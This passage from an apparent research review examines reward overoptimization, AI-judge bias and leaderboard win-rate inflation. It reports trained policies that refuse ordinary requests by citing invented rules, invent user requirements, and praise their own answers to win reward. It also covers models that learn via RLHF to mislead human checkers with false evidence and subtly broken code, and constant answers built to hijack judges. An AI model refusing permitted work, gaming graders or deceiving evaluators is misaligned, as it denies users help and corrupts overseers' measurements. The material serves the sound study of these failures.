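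Most policies trained against judges that scored without reasoning first reached the maximum reward of 9, while their gold scores rose at first and then collapsed. With larger judges, the gold scores peaked higher and fell later, as Gao and colleagues found with larger reward models, but the policies eventually overoptimized against all four sizes of judge.

For one policy and the 14-billion-parameter judge, the researchers also tried KL penalties with weights of 0.001, 0.01, 0.05 and 0.1, and the gold score fell with all four. A heavy enough penalty would prevent the drop by holding the policy at its starting point, but none of these weights prevented it while still letting the policy learn.

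Other judges wrote out their reasoning before giving a score. In the main version, they first learned to imitate gpt-oss-120b's reasoning and were then trained with reinforcement learning. Policies trained against the 4- and 8-billion-weight judges earned both high rewards from the training judge and high gold scores. The table compares these judges with several variants. The agreement column shows how closely each judge's scores matched those of gpt-oss-120b on a fixed set of answers, where 100 is perfect.

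| Judge | Agreement with the gold judge | Gold score of the policies |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Fell |
| 14B, no reasoning, with rubrics from the gold judge | 89.7 | Fell |
| 8B, reasoning learned without imitation | 86.0 | Fell |
| 8B, imitates brief reasoning (43 tokens) | 79.9 | Fell |
| 8B, imitates medium reasoning (200 tokens) | 86.0 | Mixed |
| 4B, imitates full reasoning | 85.9 | Rose to a high level |
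| 8B, imitates full reasoning (982 tokens) | 89.3 | Rose to a high level |

A judge's agreement with the gold judge on fixed answers did not predict how training against it would turn out. The judge with rubrics agreed best, but the policies trained against it were overoptimized. The 4-billion-weight reasoning judge agreed less well than either of the 14-billion-weight judges, but policies trained against it earned far higher gold scores. Training against a reasoning judge with only 1.7 billion weights still led to a decline, though a milder one than with its non-reasoning counterpart.

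#### What the high gold scores rewarded

The gold scores under the successful judges rose slowly for 700 to 1,000 steps and then rose sharply. To find out why, the researchers read 100 answers from a policy built on Llama-3.1-8B. The policy refused ordinary requests by citing an invented rule against them, then added text that praised the refusal. The gold judge gave these answers high scores, even though its prompt told it to check for answers written to win high scores. Rewriting the prompt to target this trick did not help. The policy also did very well on a public leaderboard that used a different AI judge.

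The training judge and the gold judge had the same weakness, so the comparison between them could not reveal it. If $q$ is an answer's true quality, $s$ is an error that both graders make, and $e$ is an error that only the training judge makes, then

$$\text{proxy score} = q + s + e, \qquad \text{gold score} = q + s$$

When a policy exploits $e$, only the proxy score rises and the two curves separate, but exploiting $s$ raises both scores, so the policy looks as if it has improved.

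By imitating the gold judge's reasoning, the training judge may have learned its weaknesses along with its skill. Imitation may also have removed the simpler flaws that policies exploited in the other judges, leaving the flaw shared with the gold judge as the easiest way to gain reward. The experiments do not distinguish between these explanations. Either way, a gold judge is a poor check on a training judge that learned from it. The panel of three outside models that Mahmoud and colleagues used is a safer check, though it could still share an error with their judges.

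### Curves scored by people

People share some weaknesses with AI judges, but not all. In *AlpacaFarm*, Dubois, Li and colleagues (2023) had sixteen crowdworkers compare a LLaMA 7B-based model's answers to 10,000 instructions. The researchers fitted a reward model to the crowdworkers' choices, then optimized against it with best-of-n selection, PPO (an older reinforcement learning method than GRPO), and expert iteration, which trains a policy on its own best answers. Crowdworkers also evaluated the results by comparing them with answers from Davinci003, an OpenAI model.

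As the reward model's score went up, the win rate among human raters rose and then fell, so overoptimization is not an artefact of using a model as the gold standard. Before the decline, optimization raised the win rate from 44% for the starting model to 55% for the best PPO policy.

#### Whether noisy labels cause overoptimization

Dubois and colleagues also tried to reproduce these curves with AI models in place of the crowdworkers. When a single GPT-4 prompt supplied both the training labels and the final judgments, the win rate never fell over the range they tested. Its judgments matched the human majority about as often as another person's did, but they were much more consistent than people's.

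The researchers then replaced it with a pool of 13 simulated annotators, using different models and prompts, and randomly reversed 25% of the training labels. The rise and fall reappeared. It was strongest with both changes but also seemed to occur with the random reversals alone. They conclude that inconsistent labels partly explain the strong overoptimization seen with human annotators.

This result is consistent with the theory that random noise is harmless, because that theory concerns errors that change at each grading. Here the noise entered a limited set of labels, and the researchers fitted a reward model to those labels once. Any accidental pattern in the labels became a fixed error in the reward model's weights, which the policy could exploit like any other consistent error. When two answers are close in quality, reversing a quarter of the labels halves the average signal, so estimating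 a preference equally well takes roughly four times as many comparisons.

But overoptimization can also occur without noisy labels. Gao and colleagues' gold model gave consistent labels, yet their policies were overoptimized. When Aouad and colleagues used labels that differed from the gold model's strict ranking 33.6% of the time, the peak gold score still grew roughly as $\sqrt{\log M}$. Noise seems to make a reward model less accurate for a given amount of data, which brings on overoptimization sooner.

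The clean GPT-4 curve is also limited as evidence because GPT-4 both labelled the data and judged the result. Any GPT-4 preference that people do not share would have counted as quality. In a separate comparison that avoids this problem, people judged the best PPO policy from each source of labels.

| Source of the training labels | Win rate with human raters |
|---|---|
| None (before this training) | 44% |
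| 13 simulated annotators, 25% of labels reversed | 43% |
| Single GPT-4 prompt | 50% |
| People | 55% |

The consistent GPT-4 labels were better than the deliberately noisy ones. Human labels did best despite being much less consistent than GPT-4's, probably because they reflected what the human raters wanted. This fits the view that a consistent difference in taste can do more harm than inconsistency, although the gap of 5 points is only about twice its standard error.

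The human ratings were also biased. The average answer grew from 278 to 570 characters under best-of-16 selection, and PPO lengthened answers further. Both the crowdworkers and the simulated annotators preferred longer answers, so part of the measured improvement may reflect that preference.

### When people make the same mistake

*Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) separates human approval from correctness by using two tasks with known answers. In the first, a model read a long passage, chose between two answers to a question about it, and argued for its choice. The correct answer came from three to five people who worked without a time limit. In the second, the model wrote programs, which counted as correct if they passed every test for the problem, 34 on average.

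For the reading task, the researchers trained one policy against a reward model fitted to people's verdicts on similar arguments, and another against a reward model fitted to general chatbot preferences. For programming, they first observed that people checking code mostly wrote a few simple tests, so they rewarded programs for passing the two easiest tests. People then evaluated answers the policies gave before and after training, with 3 minutes for each reading question and 10 minutes for each program.

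| Training reward | Change in human approval (points) | Human error rate before | Human error rate after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reading, verdicts on similar arguments | +6.0 | 42.9% | 58.5% |
| Reading, general preferences | +9.4 | 40.8% | 48.2% |
| Programming, two easiest tests | +14.3 | 31.3% | 45.7% |

Correctness barely changed in any of the three settings, so most of the added approval was undeserved. People also became worse at checking answers. After the policy was trained against the first reward model, their error rate on the reading task exceeded the 50% that guessing would give. On reading questions that this policy got wrong both before and after training, people accepted 41.0% of its answers before and 65.1% after. Zhou found the same pattern with an AI judge.

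Participants' comments indicate how the policies did this. On the reading task, they learned to support wrong answers with selective or invented evidence and with consistent but false arguments. Their programs contained fewer of the common errors that people look for and passed the tests that people wrote, but were still partly wrong and were harder to read.

The programming task shows why people shared the reward's error. The two-test reward correlated with human verdicts at 0.59, close to the 0.63 correlation between one person's verdicts and another's. True correctness correlated with human verdicts at only 0.49. The reward therefore predicted what people would approve better than it predicted what worked, and a policy that exploited it could be expected to fool people as well.

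People seem most likely to share a grader's error when they rely on the same shortcut, either because the grader learned it from them or because neither checks the answer fully. The untimed readers and the full set of tests did not share the grader's error. Human ratings are therefore a useful gold standard for an AI judge only if the raters have the time and skill to check what the judge might have missed. A quick preference vote can show that people like the trained policy's answers without showing that the answers are better.

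### How judge bias differs from reward-model overoptimization

In both cases, training shifts the policy towards answers that its grader overrates. The curves for non-reasoning judges look like Gao and colleagues' curves. They peak later when the grader is larger, and a KL penalty helps little.

But a bias can magnify a trait without lowering the gold score, as happened with length under three of the four judges in Liu, Harrington and colleagues' medical experiments. Gao and colleagues attribute falling gold scores mainly to errors such as rewarding length beyond the range in which it helped. A judge can also reward length merely because informative answers tend to be longer. Selecting for length then produces longer answers that are no more informative. Gao and colleagues expect this second error to slow the rise in the gold score, much as noise does, but not necessarily to reverse it, so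 a rising gold score does not show that the judge is unbiased.

The two graders' errors also tend to have different origins. A reward model goes wrong partly because it learned from too few comparisons, so more data helps. Developers can also collect new preferences on the current policy's answers and refit the reward model during training. If they do this $k$ times at equal intervals of $d$, and the constants stay the same, Gao and colleagues' formula implies a gold score of

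$$k \cdot \frac{d}{k}\left(a - c \log \frac{d}{k}\right) = d\,(a - c \log d) + c\,d \log k$$

With $a$ = 0.8 and $c$ = 0.4, a single run to $d$ = 6 ends at a gold score of 0.50. Splitting the run in half and refitting the reward model between the halves would give 2.16. Gao and colleagues did not test this prediction, and they expect it to fail when the intervals become too short.

An AI judge that follows a prompt has no equivalent step. When it grades the new policy's answers, it applies the same preferences as before, and another judge trained on its verdicts learns those preferences too. A developer can rewrite the prompt, which worked well against the self-praising science answers that Wang, Shi and colleagues found but failed against the invented refusals. In both cases, someone had first noticed the problem by reading the answers or searching them for suspicious phrases. The gold score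 alone would not have revealed the invented refusals.

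## Inflated win rates on leaderboards scored by AI judges

Developers often report a new model's rank on public leaderboards, several of which use AI judges. A policy that learned to exploit one judge in training may therefore get an inflated score from another. Liu, Yu and colleagues saw this with the policy that refused ordinary requests by citing invented rules. A high win rate can also come from good answers, so leaderboard operators adjust scores for length and formatting. The adjustment reduces the advantage of wordy answers, but it misses some exploits and lowers the scores of some models that show no other sign of exploiting the judge.

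### How verdicts become a win rate

AlpacaEval has a tested model and a fixed baseline model answer the same 805 instructions. For each instruction, a judge based on GPT-4 Turbo returns the probability that the tested model's answer is better (Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues, *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, 2024). The win rate is the average of these probabilities. GPT-4 Turbo is also the baseline, so its win rate is 50% by definition.

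Arena-Hard takes its prompts from Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Li, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *From Crowdsourced Data to High-Quality Benchmarks*, started with 200,000 of these prompts, had GPT-4 Turbo filter out vague and trivial ones, and kept 500. The judge writes its own answer first, then rates its preference between the tested model and a baseline on a five-point scale. It sees each pair in both orders, which gives 1,000 verdicts per model. A Bradley–Terry model then assigns each model $m$ a strength $\beta_m$ so that

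$$\Pr(\text{A beats B}) = \sigma(\beta_A - \beta_B)$$

where σ turns any number into a probability, as before. Equal strengths give 50%, and an advantage of 1 gives 73%. A model's score is its estimated probability of beating the baseline.

Both benchmarks predict human rankings well. For 20 leading models in April 2024, Arena-Hard's ranking had a correlation of 0.93 with Chatbot Arena's, and a length-adjusted version of AlpacaEval reached 0.92. But these correlations describe only the models that were ranked, so they don't show where a benchmark would rank a model trained to exploit a similar judge.

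### Adjusting for length

AlpacaEval's designers at first did not correct for length because people had shown biases similar to the AI judge's on the answers the designers studied. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues report that once the benchmark became a leaderboard, AI systems could exploit those biases in ways that probably would not have worked on people. For example, GPT-4 Turbo's win rate against its own normal answers rose from 50.0% to 64.3% when its prompt asked for as much detail as possible, and fell to 22.9% when the prompt asked for concise answers.

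Their correction estimates what the win rate would be if both answers had the same length. It fits a regression to the judge's verdicts, which in slightly simplified notation is

$$\Pr(\text{win}) = \sigma\left(\theta + \varphi \tanh\frac{\Delta\ell}{s} + \psi\,\gamma_x\right)$$

Here $\theta$ is the model's strength relative to the baseline, $\Delta\ell$ is the difference in length and $s$ is the standard deviation of that difference. The tanh function levels off, so a very long answer gains little more than a long one. The last term accounts for instructions on which the baseline is unusually strong or weak. After fitting the regression, the program sets $\Delta\ell$ to zero for every instruction and averages the predicted probabilities.

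Suppose a model's answers match the baseline's length on 400 prompts and are much longer on another 400. The judge prefers the model's answers on 40% of the first group and 60% of the second, so the raw win rate is 50%. For simplicity, omit the instruction term and set the length term to 0 for the first group and φ for the second. The fit gives θ = log(0.4/0.6) = −0.41 and θ + φ = 0.41, so φ is 0.81. With the length term set to zero on all 800 prompts, the win rate is σ(−0.41), or 40%. This calculation counts the whole gap between the groups as an effect of length, even if something else caused it.

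The table shows AlpacaEval win rates for four models under three prompts, one asking for concise answers, one that doesn't mention length, and one asking for detail.

| Model | Concise: raw | Concise: adjusted | Normal: raw | Normal: adjusted | Detailed: raw | Detailed: adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 Turbo | 22.9 | 41.9 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 64.3 | 51.6 |
| GPT-4 (June 2023) | 9.4 | 21.6 | 15.8 | 30.2 | 23.2 | 33.8 |
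| Claude 2.1 | 9.2 | 18.2 | 15.7 | 25.3 | 24.4 | 30.3 |
| Mixtral-8x7B | 13.7 | 23.0 | 18.3 | 23.7 | 24.6 | 23.2 |

The adjustment worked almost perfectly for Mixtral, but Claude 2.1 still scored 12 points higher with the detailed prompt than with the concise one, compared with 15 before the adjustment. Some of that gain may be real, because a detailed answer can contain more useful information. *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024) describes a similar effect in a policy based on Llama-3-8B, whose adjusted win rate ranged from 23% to 29% depending on the target length it was given.

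Length adjustment also brought AlpacaEval's ranking closer to Chatbot Arena's, raising the correlation from 0.94 to 0.98 across 38 models, although with so few models the improvement could be chance (p = 0.07). The June 2023 version of GPT-4 rose 20 places. The largest losses were among open models trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback. One was a Mistral model that Snorkel AI had trained with DPO and ran with best-of-16 selection. Its answers were more than twice as long as those of the June 2023 GPT-4, and its win rate fell from 34.9% to 30.0% after the adjustment. Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues consider the losses consistent with open models having exploited AlpacaEval's length bias, but the losses don't show whether the developers intended this.

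The length correction can be exploited. When the researchers cut most of GPT-4's answers to a few characters and left intact only some that clearly beat the baseline, the regression attributed the losses to short length. The raw win rate was 3.7%, but the adjusted one was 25.9%. A mild penalty on large length effects, which AlpacaEval now includes, reduced the adjusted rate to 12.2%. A simpler correction, which calculates separate win rates for longer and shorter answers and then averages them, inflated the score far more, by 40.8 points.

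### Adjusting for formatting as well

Chatbot Arena's operators extended the same idea to formatting. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang, in *Disentangling style and substance in Chatbot Arena*, add four style features to the Bradley–Terry model: length in tokens and the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. The probability that A beats B becomes

$$\sigma\left(\beta_A - \beta_B + \sum_k \gamma_k z_k\right), \qquad z_k \propto \frac{a_k - b_k}{a_k + b_k}$$

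where $a_k$ and $b_k$ are the amounts of feature $k$ in the two answers. The ratio makes differences relative. Answers of 500 and 520 tokens differ by only 0.02, while answers of 20 and 40 tokens differ by 0.33. Setting the style terms to zero leaves the strengths β, which determine the adjusted ranking.

AlpacaEval fits a separate length effect for each model, but here all models share the same γ values. A model therefore loses points if its answers are longer and more heavily formatted than its opponents', and gains points if they are shorter and plainer, whether or not style decided the votes in its own comparisons. Arena-Hard uses the same method, according to its documentation, *Arena Hard Auto*.

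### An 8B policy that rivals o3

Liu, Yu and colleagues tested two policies on Arena-Hard-V2, a later version of the benchmark. Both started from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The policy with the invented refusals was trained with a judge that scored single answers, and the other with a judge that compared pairs. GPT-4.1, which played no part in training, compared their answers with a baseline model's. The baseline was Gemini 2.0 Flash for 250 creative writing prompts and o3-mini for 500 hard prompts, many of them on software or mathematics.

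| Model | Creative, raw | Creative, style-adjusted | Hard, raw | Hard, style-adjusted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B policy, pairwise judge | 99.2 | 90.8 | 97.2 | 86.2 |
| o3 | 89.3 | 92.4 | 80.8 | 86.8 |
| 8B policy, single-score judge | 85.6 | 89.6 | 34.4 | 39.1 |
| Gemini 2.5 | 88.8 | 85.2 | 70.1 | 55.9 |
| GPT-4.1 | 67.6 | 78.6 | 61.9 | 60.6 |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 22.8 | 47.2 | 16.2 | 27.4 |
| Llama-3.1-Nemotron-70B | 31.8 | 36.4 | 8.7 | 8.2 |
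| OpenThinker2-32B | 35.3 | 4.2 | 28.2 | 4.0 |

The policy trained against the pairwise judge came first on both sets of prompts without style adjustment, and second to o3 with it, within the margin of error. The policy also beat the baselines more often than GPT-4.1's own answers did, even though GPT-4.1 was the judge. The tables have no entry for the untrained 8B model, but the 70B Nemotron model, built on the same Llama generation, scored only 8–9% on hard prompts. Training is very unlikely to have made an 8B model as capable as o3.

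The answers suggest another explanation. The policy added requirements that the user never gave, met them, and praised the result at length. GPT-4.1 tended to treat the invented requirements as the user's own and marked down the other answer for missing them. The researchers showed this in an example but did not measure how much it contributed to the score.

A weakness that a policy learns to exploit in one judge can therefore carry over to a judge it was not trained against. For the policy with the invented refusals, the weakness also carried over from single scores to pairwise comparisons. This policy did much better on creative writing than on hard prompts, where it still beat Claude 3.5 Sonnet. Policies that started from Qwen2.5-7B and Qwen3-4B did not reach the same level on the benchmark, so the transfer also depends on the policy.

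GPT-4.1 was also not fully independent of the training judges, which had learned to imitate the reasoning of gpt-oss-120b. OpenAI made both GPT-4.1 and gpt-oss-120b, so they may share weaknesses that a judge from another company lacks. Using Gemini 2.5 as the judge, which Arena-Hard-V2 also supports, would have better tested how widely the exploit works.

Writing its own answer first did not protect GPT-4.1 on the hard prompts, although this step worked very well in Zhou's mathematics experiments. A software task can have many good solutions, so a judge's own answer is less useful as a check than it is for a math problem with a single final number.

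### Constant answers that win

Zheng, Pang and colleagues (2024), in *Cheating Automatic LLM Benchmarks*, tested an extreme case, a "null model" that returns the same text for every instruction. Without access to the benchmark's prompts, they wrote the text to mislead the judge, a GPT-4 Turbo model from November 2023, and refined it by querying GPT-4.

| Benchmark | Constant answer | Best verified model, October 2024 |
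|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2.0, raw | 76.9% | 51.3% |
| AlpacaEval 2.0, length-adjusted | 86.5% | 57.5% |
| Arena-Hard | 83.0% | 82.6% |
| MT-Bench (1 to 10) | 9.55 | 8.96 |

Length adjustment raised the constant answer's score by almost 10 points because the answer was short. The regression treated a short answer that won as if it had overcome a disadvantage.

Constant answers that only claimed to be excellent won less than 1% of comparisons on AlpacaEval. The successful constant answers interfered with how the judge read its prompt, so their wins had little to do with a preference for style. Zheng, Pang and colleagues assumed that people would never prefer these answers and did not test this, but the assumption seems safe for text that ignores the question. Because the answers were designed by people, they show that a judge can have such a flaw, but not that ordinary training would find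 it. The 8B policies are better evidence of what training can find, because they learned their tactics from the reward alone.

### Leaderboards with human voters

Replacing the AI judge with people removes some of these flaws, but not the preference for style. When Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang applied style adjustment to Chatbot Arena's human votes, GPT-4o-mini and Grok-2-mini dropped below most of the leading models, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet and Llama-3.1-405B rose substantially. Length had by far the largest effect of the four style features, whereas formatting usually mattered more in the audits of AI judges. But the audits changed one feature at a time in otherwise matched answers, while the length of Arena answers also varies with their content.

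LMArena's *Does Sentiment Matter Too?*, published after the site was renamed, adds the number of emojis and how positive or negative the answer sounds to the adjustment. Scale AI runs a similar leaderboard that also adjusts for loading time, and its *SEAL Showdown Tech Report* describes strong user preferences for length and formatting.

#### Llama 4 Maverick

In April 2025, Meta promoted its Llama 4 Maverick model with a high LMArena ranking. The ranking was for an "experimental chat version", not the model Meta released. LMArena published more than 2,000 comparisons, and The Decoder's *Meta's Llama 4 models show promise on standard tests* (2025) reports that the experimental version's answers were consistently longer and more formatted, with frequent emoticons. Willison (2025) quotes LMArena's statement that Meta should have made clearer that this was "a customized model to optimize for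 human preference". LMArena then changed its policies.

The experimental version ranked second, or fifth with style adjustment. A few days later, the released version ranked 32nd. Style adjustment removed only a small part of this gap. The rest could come from appealing traits it did not cover, such as tone, or from real differences between the two models. Ranks also exaggerate the gap, because many models' scores differed only slightly, according to The Decoder. Meta has not said what reward it used, so the episode is weak evidence about AI judges, but it suggests that developers can optimize for human voters' tastes too.

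*The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) reports that Meta tested 27 private variants on the leaderboard before releasing Llama 4. Picking the highest score from many variants is best-of-n selection applied to whole models, and it inflates that score even if the variants are equally good. With 27 equally good variants, the highest score would be about two standard errors above the true value on average.

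The same study estimates that Google and OpenAI had each received about a fifth of the board's data, and that training on such data can raise a model's Arena-Hard score by up to 112% in relative terms (for example, from 20% to about 42%). It interprets the gain as overfitting to the board. The win rate alone cannot show whether that is right, because practice on similar prompts might also improve the answers. Arena, as the site is now called, has published a reply to criticism of its board. It defends showing the best models more often, whoever made them, and says that the biggest labs often have several of the best.

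Both kinds of leaderboard were still in use in 2026. Arena's *Leaderboard Changelog* lists new models added to its text, code and agent leaderboards in October, and researchers still test policies on Arena-Hard, as Liu, Yu and colleagues did in March.

### When a high win rate points to exploitation

The Arena-Hard results show that a drop in win rate under style adjustment is an unreliable sign that a model exploited the judge's stylistic biases, with both false positives and false negatives. On creative writing, adjustment cut the pairwise-trained policy's odds of winning from 124:1 to about 10:1, a factor of roughly 12. It cut OpenThinker2-32B's odds by the same factor, but nothing else suggests that this model exploited the judge, and it may simply write long answers. The policy with the invented refusals gained 4 to 5 points from the adjustment, and the constant answer gained almost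 10, since neither relied on the features that the regression measures.

If the judge prefers a model's answers much more often than people do when comparing the same answers, that is better evidence, because it suggests that something sways the judge but not people. But the judge may have noticed errors that hurried voters missed. Agreement between the judge and people doesn't prove that the model's answers are better either, since Wen and colleagues' policies won more human approval without becoming more correct. Sometimes reading the answers is enough to reveal the problem, as with the refusals, because a user who asks for an essay doesn't want the model to invent a rule against writing one.

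Adjusting scores for style can leave out part of what users want. A clear layout can make instructions easier to follow, and the people who vote on these boards prefer it. Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang accept that presentation matters and publish both raw and style-adjusted rankings. The raw ranking is a better guide to which answers voters will like, but a worse guide to what happens under optimization, because a preference that people and judges share on ordinary answers may not extend to the much longer answers that a trained policy writes.

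Adjusting scores for bias can also remove the effect of real quality. Suppose extra length raises the log-odds of winning by 0.2 through bias alone, and the useful content that always comes with it adds another 0.4. A regression that includes only length attributes the full 0.6 to length. A model that writes these longer answers and otherwise equals the baseline wins 65% of comparisons. Removing only the bias would leave 60%, but the adjusted score is 50%, so the model gets no credit for its better content.

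Li, Angelopoulos and Chiang acknowledge this problem, noting that a worked explanation makes an answer to a reasoning question both longer and better. Arena gives a similar warning about positive tone. Its researchers propose randomized trials that would vary length and formatting independently of content, much as the audits with edited answers do.

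## Correcting rewards for length and style before training

Leaderboards adjust win rates for length only after the policy has learned to write long answers. Developers can also correct the score before a policy trains on it. Researchers devised most of these corrections for reward models, but several would work on any score, including an AI judge's.

### A charge per character

The simplest correction subtracts a fixed amount for every character:

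$$r'(x, y) = r(x, y) - \alpha\, \ell(y)$$

Here $\ell(y)$ is the answer's length. *Post-hoc Reward Calibration* (Huang, Qiu and colleagues, 2024) tested this penalty with α at 0.001, a value taken from earlier work. That value suits only reward models whose scores span several points. On a judge's scale from 0 to 1, it would subtract 2 points for 2,000 extra characters, so the shortest answer would nearly always score highest.

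The penalty cancels the bias exactly only if every extra character earns the same undeserved bonus and the developer knows how large that bonus is. Training magnifies an error in the penalty just as it magnifies the original bias. In the earlier bell-curve model, a bonus of $b$ per standard deviation of length made answers $b/\beta$ standard deviations longer, and a penalty of α changes this to $(b - \alpha)/\beta$. With $b$ and β both at 0.02, answers still grow by a quarter of a standard deviation at α = 0.015 and shrink by half a standard deviation at α = 0.03.

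Results after training are mixed. Liu, Harrington and colleagues used a penalty to halve the length of their medical policy's answers, with no loss of quality on HealthBench. But the length penalty that Rafailov and colleagues added to DPO did not stop overoptimization.

### Subtracting the average effect of length

Huang, Qiu and colleagues estimate the bias from the scores instead of guessing it. They assume that a score is the sum of a true reward and a bias that depends only on length:

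$$r(y) = r^*(y) + b(\ell(y))$$

To estimate the bias at a given length, they average the scores of many answers of about that length. Call this average $m(\ell)$. The corrected difference between two answers is then

$$\Delta' = r(y_1) - r(y_2) - \left[m(\ell_1) - m(\ell_2)\right]$$

Suppose answers of about 3,000 characters score 0.62 on average and answers of about 1,000 characters score 0.50. A long answer that scores 0.70 beats a short one that scores 0.63 by 0.07. Correcting for length subtracts the 0.12 difference between the averages, which leaves −0.05, so the short answer wins. It scored 0.13 above the average for its length, while the long answer scored 0.08 above.

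The result of a plain average depends on how close in length two answers must be to count as similar. The researchers therefore prefer to fit a weighted line around each length, giving the most weight to answers closest to that length and little weight to outliers. Correcting 300,000 scores takes 30 seconds on one processor and doesn't require retraining the reward model.

On RewardBench, a test of whether reward models pick the better of two answers, the correction raised scores by an average of 3.11 points across 33 models. It helped strongly biased models most and hardly changed the others. Huang, Qiu and colleagues also report that the method works for markdown formatting and when GPT-4 is used as a pairwise judge.

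Huang, Qiu and colleagues then used the corrected scores in training. A policy wrote five answers to each of about 60,000 instructions, the corrected scores determined which answers counted as preferred, and the policy trained on the resulting pairs with DPO. The researchers tested four combinations of policy and reward model and report consistent gains in AlpacaEval's length-adjusted win rate. That measure also removes the fitted effect of length, so it favours a method that does the same. It can show that answers improved for their length, but not that the policy wrote answers of a better length.

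### When length carries information

The method requires enough answers at every length and a bias that changes gradually with length. Its most demanding assumption is that true quality doesn't depend on length. If quality does depend on length, the method also removes credit for useful content, as length adjustment can on leaderboards. If only 0.04 of the 0.12 in the worked example came from bias, the long answer should have won by 0.03. Rubric training often violates this assumption. In the bicarbonate example, correcting for length would remove part of the credit for the worked steps and the patient's data.

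Length and quality are easier to separate in mathematics, where a program can check the answers. Some reinforcement learning methods train a critic, a network that predicts the policy's reward, alongside the policy. In *Unlocking the Critic*, Li, Li and colleagues (2026) studied a critic that learned to estimate the probability that an answer was right. They froze it and used its estimates as the reward to further train a policy based on Qwen3-4B. This reward, which came from neither a prompted AI judge nor a model of people's preferences, was biased against long answers.

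Across 16,384 answers, the critic's average score fell from 0.88 for the shortest tenth to 0.13 for answers at the length limit. Accuracy fell slightly more, from 0.92 to 0.14, so most of the drop was justified. But the critic also had a bias against length of 0.2 to 0.3, because its score fell from 0.92 to 0.61 among right answers alone and from 0.37 to 0.17 among wrong answers alone. Subtracting the average score at each length would have removed the whole drop of 0.75, including the part that correctly reflected the lower accuracy of long answers.

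Li, Li and colleagues therefore estimated the effect of length separately among right and wrong answers, using 512 answers that the program had checked. Even this correction reduced accuracy slightly, as the probability that a right answer outscored a wrong one fell from 0.959 to 0.941. Scores also still depended somewhat on length. Longer answers still scored lower among right answers, but now scored higher among wrong ones.

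No program can supply those 512 verdicts for letters of complaint, so a developer would need experts to grade a few hundred answers before fitting such a correction.

### How a policy uses the remaining bias

Li, Li and colleagues tested the correction in four training runs, using different amounts of it. They measured the correction's strength by comparing how much it varied within a group of eight answers with the average score gap between right and wrong answers. Before these runs, the policy's accuracy on AIME 2026 was 21.2%. Training on the checking program's verdicts instead of the critic's scores raised accuracy to a peak of 25.0%.

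| Strength of correction | Training steps | Change in answer length | Highest AIME accuracy | Final AIME accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 87 | −35% | 23.8% | 17.1% |
| 16% | 141 | −4% | 24.2% | 22.1% |
| 34% | 220 | +13% | 25.4% | 19.6% |
| 56% | 257 | +34% | 29.2% | 16.2% |

Without a correction, the policy exploited the critic's bias by writing shorter answers, but with the strongest correction it wrote much longer ones. By the end of that run, 97% of its answers hit the length limit, and it stated its result an average of 68 times per answer, up from about twice. Extra length may have increased the reward because the correction made long wrong answers score higher than short wrong ones, though the researchers did not establish this.

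The figures are rough, because AIME 2026 has only 30 problems and the researchers ran each setting once, for different numbers of steps. But three of the four policies finished below their starting accuracy, and the fourth, whose responses barely changed in length, gained only about a point. A developer who wanted the peak of 29.2% would have had to stop the run at that point, which requires a gold standard.

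What kept length stable was a threshold. In the version that the researchers recommend, an answer earns 1 if its corrected score exceeds a cut-off and 0 otherwise:

$$\hat r(y) = \begin{cases} 1 & \text{if } v(y) - b(\ell(y)) > \tau \\ 0 & \text{otherwise} \end{cases}$$

Here $v$ is the critic's score and τ is the threshold. Once an answer passes, changing its length to raise the score further does not increase the reward. In three runs of at least 310 steps, average length stayed within 13% of its starting value. At step 300, one of these policies averaged 41.1% on four test sets, compared with 41.8% after training on the program's verdicts and 40.0% before training. In a run that used a threshold without the correction, answers became 20% shorter within 100 steps and accuracy fell by 4 points.

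A threshold also discards information about how good an answer is. Yue and Vance's strict thresholds turned judges' mild doubts about former capitals into widespread refusals, so a threshold that prevents one kind of drift may cause another.

GRPO makes an imperfect correction more harmful. Answers in a group differ in length, so subtracting the group's mean doesn't remove the correction, and dividing by the standard deviation enlarges it. When Li, Li and colleagues repeated the strongest setting but calculated advantages within each group, more than 90% of answers hit the length limit from step 150, rather than from step 231 as with their usual method.

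### Changing the grader

Other methods build the correction into the grader. ODIN, which Chen and colleagues introduced in 2024, gives a reward model two outputs, one for length and one for quality, so a policy can train on the quality output alone. This avoids choosing a penalty, but it requires training a reward model, so it doesn't apply to an AI judge that only follows a prompt. It also has the same problem as subtraction, because useful detail and padding both make an answer longer.

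Developers can also train the judge on pairs of answers that differ only in style. In the earlier model of a verdict, $\sigma(\alpha\,\Delta q + \beta\,\Delta\ell)$, $\Delta q$ is zero for such a pair because the answers are equal in quality. If the longer answer is labeled the winner in half of these pairs, the best-fitting β is also zero. If the longer answer always loses, the judge can learn to penalize length, and a policy trained against it will write answers that are too short.

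This method assumes that an edit can change the style without changing the content, which is easier with bold text than with length. Park and colleagues took a related approach in 2024, which Huang, Qiu and colleagues describe as identifying six biases in judge models and using language models to write extra training data to counter them. Success on such pairs shows that the judge has improved on them, but only a training run can show whether a policy finds other ways to exploit the judge.

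### An Indic judge and its length controls

Raj, Pasunuti and colleagues (2026), in *A Sovereign, Indic-First, Reasoning Model*, describe such a run at Gnani.AI, which builds models for Indian languages. They trained a judge with 26 billion weights to compare two answers, then trained a policy against it in an experiment separate from the model they released. On the hard part of RM-Bench, where the answer that is worse in substance has the better style, the judge chose correctly in 86.4% of cases, compared with 77.4% for a judge with 235 billion weights.

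#### Comparing answers around a ring

For each prompt, the policy generated sixteen answers. Comparing every pair would have taken 120 calls to the judge, so the researchers arranged the answers in a ring and compared each one only with its two neighbours, which took sixteen calls. Each answer appeared once in first position and once in second.

A simple model shows why this cancels position bias. Suppose the judge's margin for a pair is the difference between the two answers' scores plus a bonus $h$ for whichever comes first. Adding up the two margins for answer $i$ gives

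$$(s_i - s_{i+1} + h) + (s_i - s_{i-1} - h) = 2s_i - s_{i+1} - s_{i-1}$$

The bonus disappears if it is the same for every pair, but a preference for length remains because it is part of $s_i$ and so affects both of a long answer's comparisons. Saving the 104 calls also adds noise, since the total depends on which neighbours an answer happens to have.

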